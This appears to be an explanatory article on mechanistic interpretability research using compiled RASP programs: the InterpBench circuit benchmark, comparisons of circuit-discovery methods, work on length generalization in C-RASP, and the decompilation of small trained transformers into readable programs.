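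| Loss | Swapped in the compiled model | Swapped in the new model | Output the new model should give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | a component of the circuit | the component assigned to it | the compiled model's output after the swap |
| Strictness | nothing | an unassigned component | the correct output for the base input |
| Behavior | nothing | nothing | the correct output for the base input |

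On the base input "xacx", the compiled fraction program outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. If the output of the MLP that computes `is_x` is replaced with its output on the source input "axcc", the `is_x` values become 0, 1, 0, 0 and the program's output becomes 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The interchange loss trains the new model to give this same output when its corresponding MLP is swapped. The strictness loss trains it to keep the original output when an unassigned head is swapped instead.

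Components outside the circuit often affected the output in models trained with an earlier version of this method, which had no strictness loss. With the strictness loss, these components had almost no effect in the 16 models that Gupta and colleagues evaluated in detail. The largest effect came from a component of the fraction model, which changed the output in 9% of swaps.

Two comparisons with ordinarily trained transformers provide evidence that InterpBench models are realistic. On the fraction task, the InterpBench model's weight distribution had a divergence of 0.16 from an ordinary model's, compared with 6.87 for the compiled model. The researchers also removed everything that ACDC rejected, at a range of thresholds, and tracked how accuracy changed. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the ordinary model was 0.80 for InterpBench models and 0.57 for compiled ones.

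This realism makes it less certain that the circuit is the whole mechanism. When the researchers replaced all the components outside the circuit with their average activations, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. The fraction model's accuracy fell to zero when they accepted errors of up to 0.05, but was 84% when they accepted errors of up to 0.25. They suggest, plausibly, that changing so many components at once produces abnormal activations. But the strictness loss for these 16 models swapped only one component at a time, so it could not rule out components that substitute for each other. For the 69 models they added later, they swapped random groups of components outside the circuit to discourage this.

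### Which discovery methods did best

Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC with four other methods on the 16 models. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn a mask that removes as much of the model as possible while preserving its output. One version masks components (nodes) and another masks edges. Edge attribution patching is faster than ACDC's edge-by-edge search because it uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once. A variant with integrated gradients averages the gradients over several steps between two inputs, which makes the estimates more reliable.

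| ACDC compared with | p-value | Chance that ACDC has the higher AUC on randomly drawn models |
|---|---|---|
| Node subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 74% |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 0.028 | 54% |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.00006 | 91% |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 56% |

ACDC clearly beat node subnetwork probing, whereas the 2023 comparison had found no clear difference between the two. Plain edge attribution patching did worst. ACDC's advantage over edge subnetwork probing was statistically significant but very small. The researchers conclude that the integrated-gradients variant of edge attribution patching is as good as ACDC, but a p-value of 0.099 from 16 models shows only that the experiment didn't find a clear difference.

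The ranking may also partly reflect how the models were made. The InterpBench models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the models passed every intervention test. Small gradients would put methods that depend on them at a disadvantage, though integrated gradients seem to avoid the problem.

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), missed edges accounted for 72% to 81% of the errors that three methods, including both forms of edge attribution patching, made on InterpBench. Researchers who use these methods therefore have more reason to worry about missing edges than extra ones.

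Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, trained a network on known circuits and had it predict the circuits of 16 models it had not seen, with a median AUC of 0.946. They also found that InterpBench is less varied than its size suggests. One released model was defective, and 48 others had the same circuit as one of eight models that they kept. Many of the programs apply a function such as sine or cube to each number, which takes only one MLP. They tried to add models from 30 further programs, but 21 of these produced transformers that failed to reproduce the program's behavior.

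A RASP program can also explain what each part of a circuit does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) labeled 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits by tracing each one back to its RASP variable. They then gave language models the circuits without the programs and had them form hypotheses and run interventions. Because the programs were obscure, the models were unlikely to be repeating published explanations. The best model at choosing a component's role from five options was right for 79% of components, and the best at describing a circuit's overall task was right for 83% of circuits. Free-text descriptions of components scored at most 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually started with reasonable hypotheses but went wrong when testing them, because their plans were incomplete or their code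 failed.

### Getting enough programs

A benchmark needs many programs, and RASP programs are slow to write by hand. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tested whether language models could write them. A program counted as correct only if it matched a Python function on 1,000 inputs and compiled into a transformer that also matched it. GPT-4-turbo, with 20 examples in its prompt and five attempts per task, solved 57 of 101 tasks, and its successes were mostly among the shortest programs. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python, so the difficulty was mainly with RASP. These scores are from the first half of 2024 and probably understate what current models can do.

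The researchers wrote the missing programs themselves and released 121 in total, 59 of which Gupta and colleagues used in InterpBench. They recommend the collection for testing methods but not for developing them, because a method tuned to such sparse weights might not work on other models.

### Telling algorithms apart

Known programs can also help calibrate a method that compares models without identifying their algorithms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* introduces a measure called congruity, which estimates whether two models work the same way. The procedure makes a variant of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then checks whether each model's internal representations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Congruity is 0 if they are always closer to the variant's, and 1 if they are closer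 to the variant's only half the time.

The test task was to decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Six RASP programs solved it, four by sorting the numbers and two by counting to detect duplicates. InterpBench's training method turned each program into 100 different transformers. All of them had at least 96% accuracy, so accuracy could not have told them apart. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

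After this calibration, the researchers compared language models on indirect object identification. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. But the comparison depended on those findings, because making the variants requires knowing which components are outside the circuit.

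### What a passing score is worth

Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement, not full validation. Compiled models will always be simpler than real language models, and a method could pass by exploiting that simplicity, for instance by reading each variable from its own dimension. Failure is stronger evidence. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny model won't be reliable on a large one. There may be exceptions, because a method can depend on a property that trained models have and the test models lack. Plain edge attribution patching could be one, if the unusually small gradients caused its low score.

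## Extracting programs from trained transformers

Tracr can build a transformer that runs a short RASP program, but that does not show whether ordinary training ever produces such a transformer. The 2021 experiments gave mixed evidence, since most of the trained models solved their tasks with attention that did not match the program. Testing a program against a model also requires someone to think of the right program first. Decompilation produces a readable program from a trained model's weights, so it could find an algorithm that nobody had proposed.

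### Two earlier approaches

One approach is to train a second network to translate a transformer's weights into a program. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled each one with Tracr. They trained a decompiler, adapted from a speech-to-text model, to recover each program from its compiled weight matrices. On 1,000 new programs, it reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its outputs computed the same function as the original.

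The 73% figure is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because different programs often compute the same function. Of 10,000 sampled random programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as another program on 1,000 test inputs, but only about 5% were exact duplicates. A larger obstacle to extracting programs from trained transformers is that the decompiler learned only from Tracr's sparse weights, which look very different from trained ones. The decompiler also has about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it decompiles.

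The other approach changes the transformer so that people can read it after training. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen designed a modified transformer that can be trained by gradient descent and then automatically converted into a discrete program. Each module reads a few chosen variables and writes its output to a new variable, so results don't mix in one shared vector. In 2025, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son introduced Adaptive Transformer Programs, aiming to narrow the performance gap between such models and ordinary transformers.

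These models mostly work with categories or a fixed range of values. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to continuous numbers. In its Discrete Transformer, each head learns to copy a number from a single position, and each small MLP combines two numbers. After training, the researchers check whether a head always reads from a fixed distance back or always picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. They then search for a formula that fits each MLP. On a task about the parity of the last two bits, this method recovered the formula for "exclusive or".

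Zhang and colleagues also found that different constraints on the architecture led to different but equivalent programs. This gives researchers some control over which program they get, but it also makes a program from a constrained model weak evidence about what an ordinary transformer would learn.

### The length-generalization conjecture

Research on length generalization, the ability to stay correct on inputs longer than any in training, gives a reason to expect short programs in some ordinary transformers. A model should handle longer inputs if it has learned a general algorithm rather than patterns specific to short inputs.

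Even when a task has a RASP program, a transformer trained on it may fail on inputs longer than those it saw in training. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained small transformers to copy strings of a's and b's, to swap the two letters, and to reverse the string. All three tasks have RASP programs with one or two layers. Models trained on strings of 31 to 40 letters failed as soon as the strings got longer. When copying or swapping, they usually began correctly but stopped too early. When reversing, they got even the beginning wrong, but these models had only one layer, and the RASP program for reversal needs two.

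Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have a short program in RASP-L. This dialect of RASP leaves out operations that transformers struggle to learn, such as most arithmetic on positions. The 2021 RASP program for reversal is not valid in RASP-L because it computes `len - indices - 1`.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the conjecture more precise with C-RASP, or counting RASP, whose programs count the positions so far that meet a condition and compare sums of these counts. They proved that an idealized learner generalizes to longer inputs on any task that C-RASP can express. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give an example that checks brackets nested at most four deep, with a as the opening bracket and b as the closing one. In simplified notation, where `#a` is the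 number of a's so far, it is:

```
bounded = (#a - #b >= 0) and (#a - #b <= 4)
always  = bounded has held at every position so far
accept  = always and (#a == #b)
```

On "aabb", the difference `#a - #b` is 1, 2, 1 and then 0, so the program accepts. On "abba", it is 1, 0, −1 and then 0. The final counts are equal, but `always` is false because the second b closes a bracket that was never opened, so the program rejects it. C-RASP can't express parity, the task of deciding whether the number of a's is even, and transformers have repeatedly failed to generalize on it in experiments.

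The 2025 proof left open how long the training strings must be. Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of a C-RASP program, even for programs with only two levels of counting. An algorithm that could do so could also decide whether two programs are equivalent, by comparing them on every string up to that length. But a C-RASP program can encode a polynomial equation so that it accepts some string only if the equation has a whole-number solution, and no algorithm can decide for every equation whether it has one. For a smaller fragment of C-RASP, which matches transformers with fixed numerical precision, an algorithm can calculate a sufficient length, but that length grows exponentially with program size.

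*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses an apparent counterexample to the C-RASP version of the conjecture. C-RASP can express parity for strings with at most k a's, because a program can list the allowed counts (0, 2, 4 and so on). Yet transformers fail to generalize on this task even when k is 50. The researchers attribute this to program size, since the list grows in proportion to k, whereas a test for "more than k a's" only has to store the digits of k. Their upper bound on the number of training examples is exponential in program size, which makes it exponential in k for bounded parity but polynomial in k for the threshold test, on which transformers do generalize. The bound is consistent with the failure on parity but doesn't prove that the task needs that many examples. It suggests that the program has to be short, a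 condition that the C-RASP version of the conjecture had dropped.

Two other papers give numerical guarantees. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) treats C-RASP as too broad a target and gives bounds for fixed-precision transformers instead. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) starts from a particular C-RASP program and bounds the number of examples a larger transformer needs to learn it.

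Because C-RASP has an exact definition, software can also write and check its programs. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) translate C-RASP into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that already has powerful checkers. These can test whether two programs accept the same strings at every length, though no checker can settle every case. They also search for a program that fits given examples of accepted and rejected strings. Finding and checking a program took at most 300 seconds per benchmark. The search does not examine a transformer, so the program it finds may differ from the one a model learns from the same examples.

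### Turning a trained model into a program

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs from small GPT-2-style transformers trained in the ordinary way. The programs are written in Decompiled RASP, or D-RASP, a dialect that is closer to a real transformer than the original language. In D-RASP, selectors contain scores of any size, `aggregate` applies a softmax to them, and the program outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. D-RASP variables are vectors with readable entries, usually one for each possible token or position.

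The first step rewrites the whole model as a D-RASP program. At the input, the residual stream is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. An attention score is a product of two such sums, so it expands into four terms, just as (a + b)(c + d) does. The terms compare token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position, and each becomes a `select` with its own matrix. The head's output also splits into an average of tokens and an average of positions, and the next layer splits these variables further. The program has one variable for each path information can take through the network. Its length therefore grows exponentially with depth, from 56 lines for one layer of four heads to 16,201,616 lines for four such layers.

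Layer normalization gets in the way of this splitting. It divides each vector by its standard deviation, which depends on all the paths at once. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the division:

(x − mean) / (standard deviation) · γ + β → (x − mean) · γ′ + β

Here γ and β are parameters of the trained model, and γ′ is the new constant. The translation is exact only if this replacement leaves the model's behavior unchanged. The researchers note that Baroni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to satisfy the assumption with little loss of performance. But Huang and colleagues don't fine-tune the models they decompile, so the assumption has to hold for each model as it is.

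The second step is to prune the program. Each connection gets an adjustable gate, and closing the gate replaces the connection's signal with the same constant for every input. Gradient descent adjusts the gates to keep the outputs close to the original model's while leaving as few gates open as possible. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the researchers first remove whole connections between heads and MLPs, then split the remaining connections into paths, and finally prune individual `select` terms.

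They then try to replace the remaining matrices with simple primitives. For instance, an identity matrix selects keys equal to the query, and an identity matrix shifted by one can select the previous position. They also try to split each MLP into functions of one variable and match these to primitives. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of `select` operations, 30% of output projections and 19% of MLP operations. A person has to interpret the rest from heat maps. Readers can open these line by line on the project page, *Decompiling Transformers*.

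An extraction succeeds if the program gives the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the two agree at every position scored during training. The test inputs have up to 150 tokens, three times the maximum in training. The successful programs matched the model on 95% of inputs on average.

Such a program is more general than most circuits, which tend to apply to one input template. In a copying task, the token to copy could be at any position, so a circuit would need a connection from each one, while a program needs only one `select`.

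### The extracted programs

Huang and colleagues trained models with one to four layers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule). For each task, they tried many sizes and settings and kept the model that did best on longer inputs.

| Type of task | Generalized to longer inputs | Successful extractions among these | Did not generalize | Successful extractions among these |
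|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks without length generalization were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated tokens.

For the task of finding the most frequent token, the 56-line and 16,201,616-line translations both shrank to an equivalent three-line program:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
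logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

With no selector, attention is uniform, so `a1` holds each token's share of the input. The second line uses these shares as scores, and the token with the largest share is selected.

The method recovered the two-step stored-token program from a model that copies strings without repeated tokens. A model that copies such strings backward uses a mirror image of that program, which finds the current token in the input and writes the token before it. This program doesn't require the length of the input, unlike the 2021 program for reversal.

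The extracted sorting program differs from both methods in the 2021 experiments. Those models produced the whole sorted list at once, whereas this one writes one number at a time. At each step it picks the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one. For the list 10, 15, 4, 9, the steps are:

| Current token | Larger numbers in the list | Next output |
|---|---|---|
| separator after the list | (start with the smallest) | 4 |
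| 4 | 9, 10, 15 | 9 |
| 9 | 10, 15 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | none | end marker |

The `select` matrix gives the highest scores to numbers just above the current one. The head's average therefore consists mostly of the correct next number, and an MLP makes the largest entry dominate. When no larger number exists, attention spreads out, and the MLP converts the resulting mixture into the end marker. The program assumes that all the numbers are different, as they were in training. With two 9s in the list, it would write 9 once and move on to the next larger number.

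The program for brackets nested at most four deep predicts which tokens may come next. It first takes the same uniform average, which gives the shares of a, b and the BOS token. BOS occurs once, so its share is the unit for counting, as in the 2021 histogram program. An MLP then applies three rules: a may follow if #a − #b is less than 4 · #BOS, b may follow if #a is greater than #b, and the string may end if #a equals #b.

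| Input so far | Shares of BOS, a, b | May a follow? | May b follow? | May it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS a b | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | yes | no | yes |
| BOS a a b | 1/4, 2/4, 1/4 | yes | yes | no |
| BOS a a a a | 1/5, 4/5, 0 | no | yes | no |

Unlike the C-RASP program for the same language, this one doesn't check that the brackets were valid at every earlier position. It would allow the invalid string "ba" to end, because it has equal numbers of "a" and "b". The model could do without the check because its training data contained only valid strings. Someone writing a program from the definition of the language would probably have included the check, and so described this model incorrectly.

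Extraction can also show that two models solve the same task differently. The researchers decompiled two models that copy strings in which no pair of neighboring tokens repeats. One program uses an elementwise operation to encode combinations of three tokens, and the other uses only attention.

### What a failed extraction means

The successes are good evidence that some ordinarily trained transformers contain short programs, since each program comes from the model's own weights and matches its behavior well beyond the training lengths. But a few of the tasks were very easy. The program extracted for strings made up only of 1s, for example, doesn't read the input.

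The failures are harder to interpret because a program for a model that doesn't generalize must still match the model on long inputs, where the model's answers are often wrong and may follow no simple rule. Huang and colleagues therefore took six models that were nearly perfect at the training lengths but poor on the longest inputs, and required the program to match the model only at the training lengths. The method then worked on three of the six.

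Length generalization and successful extraction also did not always coincide when the researchers retrained models from ten random starting points per task. On copying strings with unique neighboring pairs, all ten models generalized, but extraction succeeded on only seven. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, none generalized, yet extraction succeeded on two.

The most serious challenge is that the method failed on five formal languages for which the models had perfect accuracy at every tested length. In all five, the model's behavior changed too much without its original layer normalization. One of these languages is brackets nested at most three deep. The method worked for depths of two, four and twelve, and changing the 4 to a 3 in the C-RASP program above gives a program for depth three, so a short program for the task exists. Either the model solved the task in another way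 or the method missed the program.

Another of the five is equivalent to the flip-flop language, which C-RASP can't express. The conjecture would predict the failed extraction but not the model's perfect accuracy. Huang and colleagues suggest their test strings may not have been hard enough to expose the model's errors.

Their general reply is that a model that doesn't generalize probably has no short program to find, so a failed extraction from such a model is a finding about the model. They accept that the method can miss a program when it can't linearize layer normalization or split an MLP, but consider this uncommon. They also took the models that had failed the layer-normalization test and pruned them with the original normalization in place. Most still needed many of their connections, which makes a hidden short program less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model could spread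 a simple algorithm redundantly over many components. Extraction also failed on five of the 22 tasks with length generalization, which is too many to treat a failed extraction as proof that no short program exists.

### From small models to language models

The decompiled models have at most four layers and 256 dimensions, and each performs a single task. They learn a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, while most current language models encode positions differently. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be a short RASP program, because its training text covers so much, including grammar and facts about the world. Some interpretability researchers, including Nanda, now doubt that anyone will fully reverse-engineer large models, and look for partial explanations that are useful in practice.

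Huang and colleagues think that language models may still contain short programs for particular algorithmic tasks, but they leave testing this to future work. Their main reason is that language models have induction heads, which do the same thing as the extracted copying program. However, in Redwood Research's tests, that program captured only part of what the induction heads did. Extracting programs from language models would also require a standard of success other than the 90% threshold, which compares only top predictions and so misses smaller shifts in probability.
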